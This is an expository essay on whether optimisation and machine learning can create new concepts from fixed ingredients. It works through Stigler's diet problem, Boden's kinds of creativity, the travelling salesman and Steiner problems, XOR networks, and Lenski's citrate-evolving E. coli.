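# Can machine learning and optimisation produce new concepts from fixed ingredients?

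## What optimisation, machine learning and novelty mean

Optimisation means finding the best candidate a problem allows, according to a stated measure. Machine learning means adjusting the numbers inside a computer model until it fits a set of examples or receives a high reward. Researchers now use the two together to design experiments, write programs and prove theorems. A common complaint about such work, called the fixed-ingredients objection, is that an optimiser only rearranges what people supply and so cannot produce anything new. The ingredients are fairly easy to define, but "new" is harder because it has several meanings, and a result can be new in one sense and old in another.

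### Optimisation and machine learning

In the 1940s the American economist George Stigler asked what the cheapest adequate diet would be. *Stigler's Diet Problem* describes the task as choosing daily amounts of 77 foods that give a moderately active man of 154 pounds enough of nine nutrients at the lowest cost. The foods are the primitives, the basic elements that a search starts with. A candidate is a list of 77 amounts, none below zero, and the search space is the set of all such lists. The objective is the score by which the optimiser ranks candidates, here the total price. Let xᵢ be the amount of food i, cᵢ its price per unit and aᵢⱼ the quantity of nutrient j in one unit of it. The task is to minimise c₁x₁ + … + c₇₇x₇₇ while keeping a₁ⱼx₁ + … + a₇₇ⱼx₇₇ at or above the required amount of each nutrient j.

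Stigler's answer cost $39.93 a year and consisted of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. Few people would have guessed this combination, but every item was on the list from the start. People had also chosen to minimise cost, and that choice is a real contribution. In 1947 the mathematician Dantzig devised the simplex algorithm, which made exact answers to such problems practical. Dantzig (1990) recalled that when he adapted a model of the national economy to air force planning, he had to give it an objective function "as a way to drive the system".

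The representation, the form in which people write the problem down, matters just as much. Here it fixes the candidate type, so every possible answer is a shopping list. The optimiser cannot return a recipe or a new crop, because the notation cannot express either.

*Transformation Is All You Need*, a 2026 conference paper by Luke and Cronin, describes the task of machine learning as producing a model that generalises from examples drawn from the world and that researchers can check on further examples. The adjustable numbers in the model are its parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. As Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) explain in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, the parameters determine how probable each token (a word or a piece of one) in a fixed vocabulary is to come next after a given text. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities: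 p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂), and so on. Training adjusts the parameters to make the texts in the training set as probable as possible. A shorter stage of reinforcement learning then makes outputs more probable if they score well on human feedback or on some property such as correctness.

Training is therefore an optimisation in which each candidate is a complete setting of the parameters and the objective is likelihood or reward. Nobody decides in advance what a given parameter in a language model will mean, whereas Stigler knew what each of his 77 numbers stood for.

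The simplest way to combine learning and search is a loop that generates candidates and tests them. In *Data Mining and Machine Learning in Computational Creativity*, Toivonen and Gross write this loop as two functions, gen() and eval(), and learning can supply either one. One of their examples is PIERRE, a program that invents stews. Its designers took ingredients from recipe websites and trained neural networks on users' ratings of recipes. A search procedure then generated new recipes, and the networks scored them. The designers did not have to write down what makes a good stew, whereas Stigler had to write down prices. Learning can also supply the generator. For example, a model that has learned which note tends to follow which in a collection of tunes can produce new tunes. Both arrangements can fail, because a generator that does not adapt to the task may run forever without producing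 anything that passes the test, and a model that learns from existing work easily produces pastiche.

### Four senses of "new"

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes ideas that are new to whoever produces them from ideas that are new in history. Her clearest example is BACON, a family of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed from the mid-1970s. Given experimental data from old scientific notebooks, the programs found Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law. These laws were new to the programs, although scientists already knew them. By contrast, another early program designed a three-dimensional silicon chip that earned a patent, which requires that an invention not be obvious to a skilled person.

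A result may also be new in the sense that its designers did not foresee it. A team at the University of Sussex used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to candidates and breeds from the best, to evolve oscillator circuits in real hardware. The winning circuit turned out to be a primitive radio that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour depended on accidents such as the order in which the switches had been set and a soldering iron left plugged in.

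It is less clear whether the radio was new in the stricter sense of lying outside the original search space. A candidate is new in this sense only if the starting primitives and rules could not have produced it, however long the search ran. For example, a search over open chains of atoms can never produce a ring. The radio went beyond what the designers thought such hardware could do, but it was still an arrangement of the hardware that the algorithm was allowed to rearrange.

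Finally, something can be new as a reusable concept, an idea that groups cases together and helps people describe, predict or prove things beyond the case that suggested it. BACON fits this sense better than the radio does. In working on gases, it added a constant of 273 to the Celsius temperature and so reinvented the Kelvin scale, which is useful far beyond the gas data (though it took people who already knew the scale to recognise it in the sum). The radio was unforeseen and probably new in history, but it left no general method for evolving a sensor, and Boden points out that the switch order and the soldering iron need not matter anywhere else.

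### Three kinds of creativity

Boden also distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity means searching an accepted style of thinking, or "conceptual space", for things that its rules allow but nobody has yet found, as in BACON's search for simple mathematical laws. Transformational creativity means changing the space itself. For example, chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened up aromatic chemistry.

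The fixed-ingredients objection denies that machines are capable of transformational creativity. BACON makes this objection plausible. Its programmers had told it to look for mathematical relationships, the simplest first, whereas the great step for Galileo and his successors was to ask whether mathematics describes nature at all. Boden accepts this criticism of BACON, but she answers the general objection by arguing that a program can contain rules for changing its own rules. Karl Sims's 1991 graphics program showed twelve images at a time, let a person choose one or two, and made the next set by altering the small programs that had drawn the chosen images, sometimes nesting one program inside another. The new images could look completely different from the ones they came from. But the program could not keep to a style, because the next nesting might overturn it, so Boden doubts that it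 produced new styles as well as new images.

There is also no sharp border between exploring a space and transforming it. Any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, and Boden leaves it to judgement whether a change is deep enough to count as transformation. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) restates her three kinds of creativity as search operations: drawing on a different source of structure, changing the candidate under the current rules, or changing the rules. Luke and Cronin go further and treat transformation as optimisation one level up, over ways of organising the space. On their account, the ring was always permitted, but it was so unusual that Kekulé was unlikely to see it. If they are right, a machine could transform a space by ordinary search. But somebody would still have to define the upper level and its objective, which Luke and Cronin leave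 open, so the objection would apply again at that level.

Franceschelli and Musolesi agree with the objection when it is applied to agents built on language models. They accept that such agents can show combinational and exploratory creativity, but say that an agent cannot go beyond what human language already contains, because it samples from a model of that language even when it writes its own tools. They also think such agents lack creative abduction, the invention of a new hypothesis to explain the evidence. They would accept a new programming paradigm or a novel non-Euclidean geometry as proof to the contrary. They wrote this in April 2026, before that year's AI proofs of famous mathematical problems.

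*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) objects that Boden's vocabulary makes it easy to classify a machine's work as "sophisticated search" and then conclude that it is "not really creative". Boden's own text doesn't support that inference. She says that the great majority of what professional artists and scientists do is exploration, and that even Mozart spent most of his time on it.

### From Lovelace to Turing

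The worry is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. But she also observed that the engine could solve a formula that nobody had worked out beforehand, so its results could be new to the people running it. She expected it to influence science indirectly as well, because anyone who recast mathematics in a form fit for the machine would see the subject in a new light. New concepts might therefore come from the people preparing the engine's work rather than from its calculations.

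The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered two versions of the objection. To the claim that a machine can "never do anything really new", he replied that people cannot be certain their own original work did not grow from what they were taught. He preferred the second version, that a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could answer it directly. He said machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He argued that people who think machines cannot surprise us assume that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once, which would leave no merit in working them out. He expected critics to reply that the surprise came from a creative act of his own and was no credit to the machine, but he said that being surprised by a person or a book requires the same act.

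This is a good reply if "new" means unforeseen, but not if it has one of the stricter senses, because a surprising answer may still lie inside the space that the designers laid out. Turing's closing pages are more relevant to those senses. He proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it, partly by reward and punishment. He compared changes to the machine with mutations and the experimenter's judgement with natural selection. He also asked whether a machine could be "supercritical", so that one idea put into it would give rise to a whole theory, and admitted that he had no convincing argument that it could. He had experimented with a child machine himself, but had taught it only a few things.

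### Strong novelty in science

Philosophers of science have since applied a version of the objection to machine learning. Emanuele Ratti argued in 2020 that biologists must use existing concepts to label the training examples or to interpret the results, so machine learning can extend biological theory but cannot change its basic concepts. Florian Boge argued in 2022 that deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, might prompt a radical shift in concepts. But he thought the shift would require the right geniuses to make sense of the output where little theory exists to guide interpretation.

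In *Strong Novelty Regained*, a paper in the journal *Synthese*, Heather Champion identifies an argument common to the two. It holds that strong novelty is a change in concepts, and that a model designed with old concepts will not significantly change them, so designing with old concepts curtails strong novelty. She rejects both premises. She challenges the second with the example of a neural network that predicts where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. Its training labels presupposed the old concept of an aftershock but left open the more interesting question of how aftershocks relate to the main shock. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.849 and existing theory 0.583. Researchers then studied the network's predictions and identified three physical quantities that explained nearly all the variation in them.

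Against the premise that only new concepts count, Champion lists five types of strong novelty:

- Surprise overturns a belief about whether an idea is useful.
- Blindness reduction narrows the uncertainty about an idea's usefulness, as the aftershock network did.
- Eliminating deep ignorance makes people aware of a truth that they had never considered.
- Conceptual change alters the structure of ideas in a field.
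- Local theory-independent learning proceeds without the theory that defines or explains the thing under study. One team sorted galaxies into ten new classes from 49 measured attributes, without deciding beforehand what the classes should be.

Her example of deep ignorance comes from economics. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained a model to predict, partly from photographs of defendants, whom judges would detain before trial. They then showed non-experts pairs of artificial faces that differed mainly in the model's prediction. The non-experts named two features associated with release, being "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced".

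Champion judges what people and machines achieve together, which makes sense for someone planning research but doesn't fully answer the objection. The model had picked up a pattern that nobody had noticed, but people turned it into the concept "heavy-faced" and also found the three quantities behind the aftershocks. She finds it plausible that deep networks form categories of their own, but is less sure that these amount to a stronger novelty for science, since scientists still have to interpret them.

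Any claim that a machine has produced something new therefore raises three questions. Which of the primitives, the rules for combining them, the representation and the objective were fixed at the start? What was new in the output, and in what sense? If there was a new concept, did the machine form it, or did the people who studied the output? In Stigler's diet problem, the foods, nutrients and prices were fixed, and a list of amounts was new. Stigler formed the one concept involved, that of a cheapest adequate diet, before any calculation began.

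## The travelling salesman problem and the objection from fixed ingredients

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. People supply the cities and the distance between each pair. A candidate is an order of visiting the cities, called a tour, and the objective is the tour's total length. Course material from the Open University presents the problem as the classic case of combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best combination of separate items that people supply at the start. The fixed-ingredients objection looks very strong here, because a route planner can only reorder the cities it is given.

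### How many tours there are

A tour is a loop, so it doesn't matter which city comes first. With the first of n cities fixed, there are n − 1 choices for the second, n − 2 for the third and so on, which makes (n − 1)! orders. If the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, a tour and its reverse have the same length, so the number of distinct tours is (n − 1)!/2. Five cities have 4!/2 = 12 tours, few enough to check by hand. Twenty cities have 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, and a computer checking a billion a second would take nearly two years.

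*In pursuit of the traveling salesman* (Cook, 2017) describes a 1962 contest in which Procter & Gamble offered $10,000 for the shortest route through 33 American locations. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁵ possible routes. Several contestants submitted the shortest route, but apparently nobody in the country could prove that it was the shortest.

A tour can be proved shortest without checking every tour on the list. In 1954 Dantzig and two RAND colleagues, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson, solved a larger case by hand, with one city in each of the 48 states plus Washington, D.C. They proved that no tour could be shorter than 12,345 miles and found one of exactly that length. A general method from 1962 solves the problem for n cities in a number of steps proportional to n²2ⁿ, which is about 4 × 10⁸ for 20 cities. The list of tours exists only in the sense that the cities and the rules determine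 what would be on it.

### The objection and its three readings

At its strongest, the objection runs as follows:

1. Every output of the optimiser is an arrangement of the cities that people gave it.
2. The cities and the rules for a tour settle the full list of arrangements before the search begins.
3. To pick an item from a list that is already settled is to select it, and selecting is not creating.
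4. Therefore the optimiser selects and never creates.

The same argument seems to apply to machine learning, since training picks one setting of the parameters from those the designers made possible. The argument is valid, and its first two premises are true of the travelling salesman problem. The open questions are whether premise 3 is true and whether the first two hold for more interesting problems. Luke and Cronin hold a milder version of the view. They call searching an existing space of ideas "just exploration", whether people or machines do it.

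The word "fixed" also covers three different restrictions:

- **Fixed parts.** The search cannot add a city.
- **Fixed candidate type.** The search can return a tour but not a map, a timetable or a method for finding tours.
- **Fixed objective.** The search cannot decide that scenery matters more than mileage.

All three hold for the salesman, which is why the example is persuasive. They need not hold together elsewhere.

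### Fixed parts

A fixed list may still contain things that nobody knows. The shortest route through the 33 locations was on the list in 1962, and finding it and proving that it was the shortest would have added to human knowledge. Premise 2 therefore gives no reason to expect that the results of a search will already be known.

Premise 3 has a worse problem, because it would mean that no book is new. A page of 2,000 characters, each a letter of the alphabet or a space, is one of 27²⁰⁰⁰ possible pages. Those pages include every page that anyone will ever write in those characters, and every page of every proof. Johnson, in *Search and notions of creativity*, makes the same point about melodies with a set number of notes and sentences of a set length from a finite dictionary. He adds that everything people do, creative work included, is within the space of physically possible actions. The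 essay *Is true Novelty a Mirage?* takes the idea to an absurd conclusion: if novelty were only old work plus some randomness, all art would be noisy copies of cave paintings.

This reply refutes premise 3 as a general principle, but it doesn't show that a route planner is creative. The obvious difference between a tour and a novel still needs some other explanation. Johnson points out that the size of the space can't explain it. Maximising a function over the whole numbers means searching an infinite space, but we don't think of that as open-ended creative work.

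Johnson's better suggestion concerns structure. Two melodies can resemble each other in their overall arc, how they build and release tension, or how they end, whereas a standard optimisation problem compares candidates by a single number. Some spaces also contain parts worth reusing. For example, an engineer designing a circuit breaks the job into smaller problems and remembers the solutions for next time. The best route through 33 American cities is little help to somebody planning deliveries in Germany. The reusable idea was the method that Dantzig and his colleagues devised to prove their route optimal, which later researchers built on to solve problems with thousands of cities.

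### Fixed candidate type

Suppose four towns stand at the corners of a square with sides one unit long, and a planner wants to join them with the shortest network of roads. If roads may meet only at the towns, the best network follows three sides of the square and has length 3. Adding a junction in the middle, where two diagonal roads cross, reduces the total length to 2√2, or about 2.83.

Two junctions do better still. Put them on the horizontal line through the centre, one at a distance x from the left side and the other at a distance x from the right. Each junction has two roads to the nearest corners, and another road joins the junctions. The total length is

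L(x) = 4√(x² + ¼) + 1 − 2x.

L is smallest where its slope, 4x/√(x² + ¼) − 2, equals zero. This gives x = 1/(2√3), or about 0.29, and L = 1 + √3, or about 2.73. The three roads at each junction then meet at angles of 120°.

Mathematicians call this the Steiner problem, after Jakob Steiner. ThatsMaths' *The Steiner Minimal Tree* (2015) explains that the square has two shortest networks, this one and the same one turned on its side, and that each has less symmetry than the square. Soap film can also do this optimisation. If someone joins two sheets of glass with pegs at the towns' positions and dips them in soap solution, a film forms between the pegs, and its sections meet at 120°.

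The input had four points and the output had six. Nobody supplied the two extra points, the junctions, or knew their positions beforehand, so optimisation can do more than rearrange the elements in its input. A defender of the objection can correctly reply that every point of the plane was available from the start, so the junctions are new relative to the towns but not relative to the search space. Someone also had to allow for junctions, but this means that the restriction to given points comes from how people formulated the problem, and they can lift it.

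The same freedom to add points would not shorten the salesman's tour. If a tour goes from A to B by way of an extra stop S, going straight from A to B is never longer. Every extra stop can be removed in this way, so the best tour with extra stops is no shorter than the best tour without them. (This can fail with air fares instead of distances, because a connecting flight may be cheaper than a direct one.) A road junction helps because several connections share the same stretch of road, while a salesman travels each leg separately. A route planner that can't invent a city is therefore a poor test of what optimisers can do, because an invented city would not shorten the route.

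People can also change the candidate type more drastically. For instance, they can search for programs that find tours, rather than searching for tours directly. Researchers have since done this using language models.

### Fixed objective: what learning adds

The objective in the travelling salesman problem measures the whole answer, whereas a neural network's objective usually measures only the final output and does not specify the intermediate steps. A small example is exclusive-or (XOR), a function of two inputs that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise.

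A single artificial neuron, or unit, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold. It cannot compute XOR, which requires it to switch on when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is t, then t must be at least 0 for the unit to stay off when both inputs are 0. For the unit to switch on for either input alone, w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. Their sum is then greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1, where XOR requires it to stay off.

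In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams show that one extra unit between the inputs and the output is enough. This hidden unit adds the two inputs and has a threshold of 1.5. The output unit also adds the inputs, subtracts 2 if the hidden unit is on, and has a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | Sum at hidden unit | Hidden unit | Sum at output unit | Output |
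|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | off | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | off | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | off | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | on | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The hidden unit detects that both inputs are on. This feature is a function of the inputs but is not one of them. If someone had added it to the data as a third input, a single unit could have solved the problem. The hidden unit therefore plays roughly the same role in XOR as the junctions play in the road example.

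People set the weights in this network by hand, but training can also find suitable weights, starting from small random ones. The network's error is half the sum of the squared differences between its outputs and the correct answers. A procedure called back-propagation works backwards from the output to calculate how the error would change with each weight, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. This requires units that switch on gradually, because a sharp threshold has no usable slope. According to cybertronai's *XOR*, a small network took about 558 passes through the four cases to learn the function, and only about two of several hundred runs got stuck. The training data specify the right output for each case, but not what a hidden unit should detect.

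XOR was an old function, and anyone could have named the missing feature. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) describe a more interesting case in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. They trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that two people were of the same age group or nationality. They trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees.

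The network passed the information about the person through six hidden units. After 1,500 training passes, one of them mainly distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The network also answered correctly on the four facts left out of its training. Four facts make a small test, but the success makes sense, because once the network represents people by generation and branch, what it learns about one family carries over to the other.

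Those features group cases together and help to predict new ones, which is a good part of what a concept does. The network formed the groupings, and the researchers recognised them as "generation" and "branch" when they examined the weights. They had made the weights shrink slightly after every step to make the result easier to read. They already had the concept of a generation, so it was new only to the network. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that a learner can acquire only concepts it can already express, and some setting of the weights available from the start did compute "generation". Even so, the network formed features that were not part of its fixed objective.

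### The span of ideas

The term "span", from mathematics and physics, makes the objection more exact. The span of a set of vectors is everything one can make by multiplying them by numbers and adding the results. In *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, Jeffrey Heninger (2024) applies the word loosely to all possible recombinations of the thoughts people have had. He claims that people can enlarge this span and that neural networks cannot. In his view, a network's output is always a recombination of its architecture, training data, current input and sometimes some random numbers. He would be surprised, for example, if a model trained only on photographs and naturalistic art invented cubism, or if one trained to prove theorems in Euclidean geometry invented hyperbolic geometry.

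Taken literally, the claim is false, and XOR is a counterexample. If XOR equalled ax₁ + bx₂, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would require a and b to be 1, but then the inputs (1, 1) would give 2 instead of 0. XOR is therefore outside the span of its inputs, yet a network with one hidden unit computes it. The claim is true of a network whose units only multiply their inputs by weights and add the results, because a chain of such steps is equivalent to a single one. Other networks can compute functions outside the span because their units also apply a nonlinear function, such as a threshold, to the sum.

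Heninger doesn't intend the word so literally, and he allows that recombining ideas may not be like adding vectors. But if any function of the inputs counts as recombination, no computation could produce anything else, and the claim is true by definition. Heninger then needs to explain why people are different. His reason is that a network gives the same output whenever its inputs and random numbers are the same, whereas a brain generally does not, because its cells amplify tiny disturbances. It is hard to see how this helps, since unpredictable disturbances are another source of random numbers, which he has already counted among the things a network recombines.

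Chess programs have found strategies that grandmasters later adopted, and Heninger classifies these as recombinations of chess moves, found by searching the moves directly. But one could describe almost any invention as a recombination at some lower level. Cubism, for example, could be described as an arrangement of brushstrokes. Heninger acknowledges this problem and answers that some of these lower-level spaces are too large to search. His evidence is Nicaraguan Sign Language. A school for deaf children opened in 1977 with 40 pupils and had 400 by 1983, and by 1986 the pupils had created a language with its own grammar. He argues that a few hundred children could not have found a grammar in that time by searching through possible gestures.

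This argument is much better, but it is about how much searching is needed and no longer about what search can produce in principle. It also leaves out whatever abilities the children already had. Evolution may have done much of the searching over millions of years. Heninger himself gives this account of the origin of language, though he says that nobody can confirm it.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

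People also say that neural networks only interpolate, or fill in values between known examples, and that real discovery requires extrapolating beyond them. In one exact sense, a point is "between" the examples if it lies in their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. For points on a line, the convex hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest.

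With many dimensions, a new example hardly ever falls inside the hull. Suppose there are n examples, each made up of d independent random numbers. The probability that any one number in a new example falls between the lowest and highest values so far is (n − 1)/(n + 1). The new example can lie in the hull only if all d of its numbers fall within their ranges, so the probability is at most ((n − 1)/(n + 1))ᵈ. With 1,000 examples of 10,000 numbers each, that is about two in a billion. The numbers in a photograph are far from independent, so the calculation only illustrates the problem, but a network that recognises a new photograph is probably not interpolating in this sense.

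A defender of the complaint can say that the network interpolates between examples as it represents them internally. That is more plausible, but the result then depends on the representation. In XOR, the point (½, ½) lies halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1), which both require the answer 0, and also halfway between (0, 1) and (1, 0), which both require 1. Averaging the examples therefore gives two contradictory answers. If the hidden unit's value becomes a third coordinate, the midpoints are (½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, 0), and the conflict disappears. By learning a new feature, a network changes which cases lie between which others. The 2026 essay *why greatness cannot be interpolated* likewise stresses how a system builds its representations as well as what they represent.

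The philosopher Toby Ord has added a third term, hyperbolation, for extending a pattern into a dimension along which the examples do not vary. Heninger's clearest example is analytic continuation, which extends a smooth function of ordinary numbers to complex numbers, those that include the square root of −1. The function x² becomes z², and its value at the square root of −1 is −1. Heninger objects that in most of Ord's examples somebody has already supplied the extra dimension, whereas an inventor has to work out what it should be. The road planner did not have to do this, because people had specified that junctions were allowed.

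### Who chose the representation?

People made a choice of this kind in every example so far. They allowed junctions, put a hidden layer in the network and described the families by people and relationships. The same is true of a picture by Robert Bosch, which consists of a single, nearly shortest tour through 12,000 points. The solver found the tour, but a person had the idea of drawing with tours. John Cook (2020), in *inverse optimization*, points out that Bosch solved two problems, because he first had to construct a travelling salesman problem whose solution would look like the image he wanted.

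This rejoinder is right about who deserves credit for the set-up, but that doesn't show that the optimiser contributed nothing new, because choosing to allow junctions doesn't determine where they should go. Similarly, giving the family-tree network six hidden units didn't determine that one of them would encode generations.

Design theorists have developed this reply furthest. Armand Hatchuel and Benoît Weil's C-K theory (for "concept" and "knowledge") starts from the observation that designers often work on things that do not yet exist. They define a concept as a description that is neither true nor false given what the designer knows, such as a human-powered aircraft in Leonardo da Vinci's day. Designing means refining the description while acquiring new knowledge, until the thing becomes possible. Ordinary optimisation starts later, after somebody has defined what counts as a feasible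 candidate.

Kazakçı (2014), in *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence*, uses this approach to criticise search. He says that in a problem like Stigler's, the type of solution is known in advance even though the optimal solution is not. One of his examples is a genetic algorithm that approximated the *Mona Lisa* with 39 polygons. The program scored each attempt by its distance from the painting, so he credits any intelligent act to Leonardo. He makes a similar criticism of machine learning, which he describes as finding a function that maps known objects to known categories without creating any new classes. That is a fair description of the training objective, but not always of the result, since the family-tree network sorted people into groups that were in neither its inputs nor its outputs.

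Kazakçı also argues that combinations run out. He imagines a machine that invents both new kinds of object and ways to build them. It describes each kind of object by choosing from a finite set of properties, and n properties allow only 2ⁿ − 1 descriptions, or about a million for twenty properties. Once the machine has used every description, it can invent nothing more unless it gets new properties or actions from its surroundings.

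The arithmetic is correct, but the argument is weak against machines in general. Three hundred properties would give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ descriptions, more than any machine could examine. The limit also depends on the rule that a description uses each property at most once. If sequences can be of any length, 26 letters can form infinitely many of them. A machine can also get new material from its surroundings, as the evolved circuit did when it accidentally became a radio. The argument does apply to closed systems with a small vocabulary, such as the travelling salesman problem.

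The objective is harder to open up. Kazakçı suggests rewarding candidates for being different from everything the machine has produced so far, a method called novelty search. The rule stays the same, but what scores well changes as the collection grows. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *When AI Discovers The Next Transformer* (2026), Robert Lange of Sakana AI goes further and argues that scientific progress requires problems to evolve along with their solutions. But candidates that are merely different are easy to produce, and most are worthless. Kazakçı considers choosing which novelty to pursue the central problem, and says that nobody has formulated a theory of how to do it. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing*, which reports the views of AI researcher Roberta Raileanu, similarly concludes that search works well once people know what to reward, but that they still don't know how to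 reward novelty or taste.

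## Bacteria, proteins and evolutionary search

The fixed-ingredients objection is harder to defend for evolution than for route planning, because hardly anyone doubts that evolution has produced new things. It made them from a short list of parts. DNA is a chain of four kinds of base, written A, C, G and T. Cells read a gene three bases at a time, and nearly every triplet stands for one of twenty amino acids. The amino acids join into a chain that usually folds into a protein, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does.

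### Natural selection as a search

The primitives of this search are the four bases, and a candidate is a genome. The rules of combination are copying errors, which can replace one base with another or delete, move or duplicate a stretch of DNA. Genomes that leave more descendants become more common, which works like an objective that nobody wrote down. The bases are fixed, like the cities in the travelling salesman problem, and every result is still a genome, but the objective shifts whenever the food or the neighbouring organisms change.

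There are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible chains of 100 amino acids, and many proteins are several times longer. If each of the roughly 10³⁰ bacteria on Earth had tried a new chain every second for four billion years (about 10¹⁷ seconds), together they would have tried about 10⁴⁷ chains, or one in every 10⁸³ possible chains.

Evolution therefore can't have worked through the list. In 1970 the biologist John Maynard Smith used a word game to explain what it does instead. The player turns WORD into GENE by changing one letter at a time, and every step must be a real word: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. There are 456,976 strings of four letters, but the game takes four moves. In the same way, evolution tries close relatives of proteins that already work. Each intermediate protein must be useful, but not necessarily for the job the final one will do. A copying error can also move a whole working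 part to a new place in a single step, and researchers observed this in a famous experiment.

### The citrate experiment

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, each population lives in its own container of sugary broth, and every day researchers move one hundredth of the bacteria to fresh broth. The population then has to grow a hundredfold to recover, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample so they can revive the ancestors later.

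The broth contains glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* traces the citrate to a 1950 recipe for finding certain mutants with penicillin, which killed bacteria more reliably when the broth contained citrate. Later laboratories used the broth for other purposes without changing the recipe.

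For more than 30,000 generations, no population evolved to live on the citrate, although each one underwent billions of mutations, according to the team's 2008 summary, quoted in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*. The genome has about 4.6 million bases, and each can change into three others, so only about 14 million single-letter changes are possible, and most of them must have occurred many times. By generation 31,500, one population contained bacteria that could use citrate in oxygen, and that population became larger and more diverse.

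Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, worked out from the bacteria's DNA what had changed:

1. *E. coli* already had a gene for a transporter, a protein that brings citrate into the cell. It also had the enzymes to use citrate once it was inside.
2. The transporter gene was silent in oxygen. A cell starts reading a gene at a stretch of DNA called a promoter, which acts as a switch, and this gene's promoter works only without oxygen.
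3. Further along the chromosome was a promoter that does work in oxygen. It came after the transporter gene and switched on something else.
4. A copying error duplicated the stretch that contained both and put the copy directly behind the original. If T is the transporter gene and P the promoter that works in oxygen, the order changed from T–P to T–P–T–P.
5. The original P now stood in front of the new T. The cell therefore read the new T in oxygen, made the transporter and took in citrate.

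The result is a rearrangement, since every part in the last step was already present in the first. But the ability to live on citrate in the presence of oxygen came from the order of those parts and from what happened to be in the broth, and was not itself one of the parts.

The duplication alone doesn't explain the long wait. When the team revived frozen bacteria from different dates and let them evolve again, the later ones were significantly more likely to produce citrate users, which meant that some mutation had made the trait easier to evolve by generation 20,000. Blount and colleagues found that at least three lineages had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations. All three contained bacteria capable of evolving the trait, though not equally readily. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* identifies one enzyme in which an early change made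 the trait easier to evolve and later changes improved the trait. Citrate users can now live in broth without glucose, a new environment for *E. coli*, but they are not yet well suited to it. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* reports that after 2,500 generations there, some populations seemed less fit than before and many cells were dying.

The trait was also less of a historical first than it seemed. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, a 2025 critique, points out that Hall had earlier obtained citrate-using *E. coli* in 14 days, whereas Lenski's took 15 years. The critics repeated Hall's work by giving bacteria citrate as their only source of carbon, and mutants appeared within 12 to 100 generations. These arose in the same way as Lenski's, through extra copies of the transporter gene and the capture of a promoter that works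 in oxygen. The event therefore looks much less miraculous, but Hall and the critics were trying to produce citrate-using bacteria and Lenski was not.

Biologists came up with the concept of "promoter capture", which they use to group this case with others and to work out where to look for more, but the bacteria formed no concept of any of this.

### Uses that nobody can list

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, agree that evolution creates new things but deny that an algorithm ever could. Their argument is about affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that a thing presents to an agent with a goal. An engine block is meant to drive a car, for instance, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor or as a paperweight, and one of its corners will crack a coconut. The argument runs roughly as follows:

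1. A thing has no definite number of uses, because its uses depend on who has it, what they want and what else is around.
2. Its uses have no natural order, and nobody can deduce one from another. Knowing that the block holds down paper tells you nothing about coconuts.
3. So nobody can write out the uses in advance, or write a rule that would generate them.
4. An algorithm can only search possibilities that somebody has defined in advance.
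5. Therefore no algorithm can find new uses as organisms do, and artificial general intelligence is out of reach for AI built on algorithms alone.

The citrate experiment is good evidence for the first three steps. A chemist listing the uses of citrate in 1950 would have mentioned penicillin, but probably not that *E. coli* would one day feed on citrate.

Step 4 is much weaker, because evolution doesn't have a list of uses either. Mutation rearranged the DNA, and how well the bacteria lived in the broth determined whether the new arrangement was any good. A program can likewise go through DNA sequences, shortest first, and discover their uses by testing, even though nobody can list those uses in advance. The evolved circuit that turned out to be a radio is an example, because nobody had listed radio reception among the things the hardware could do.

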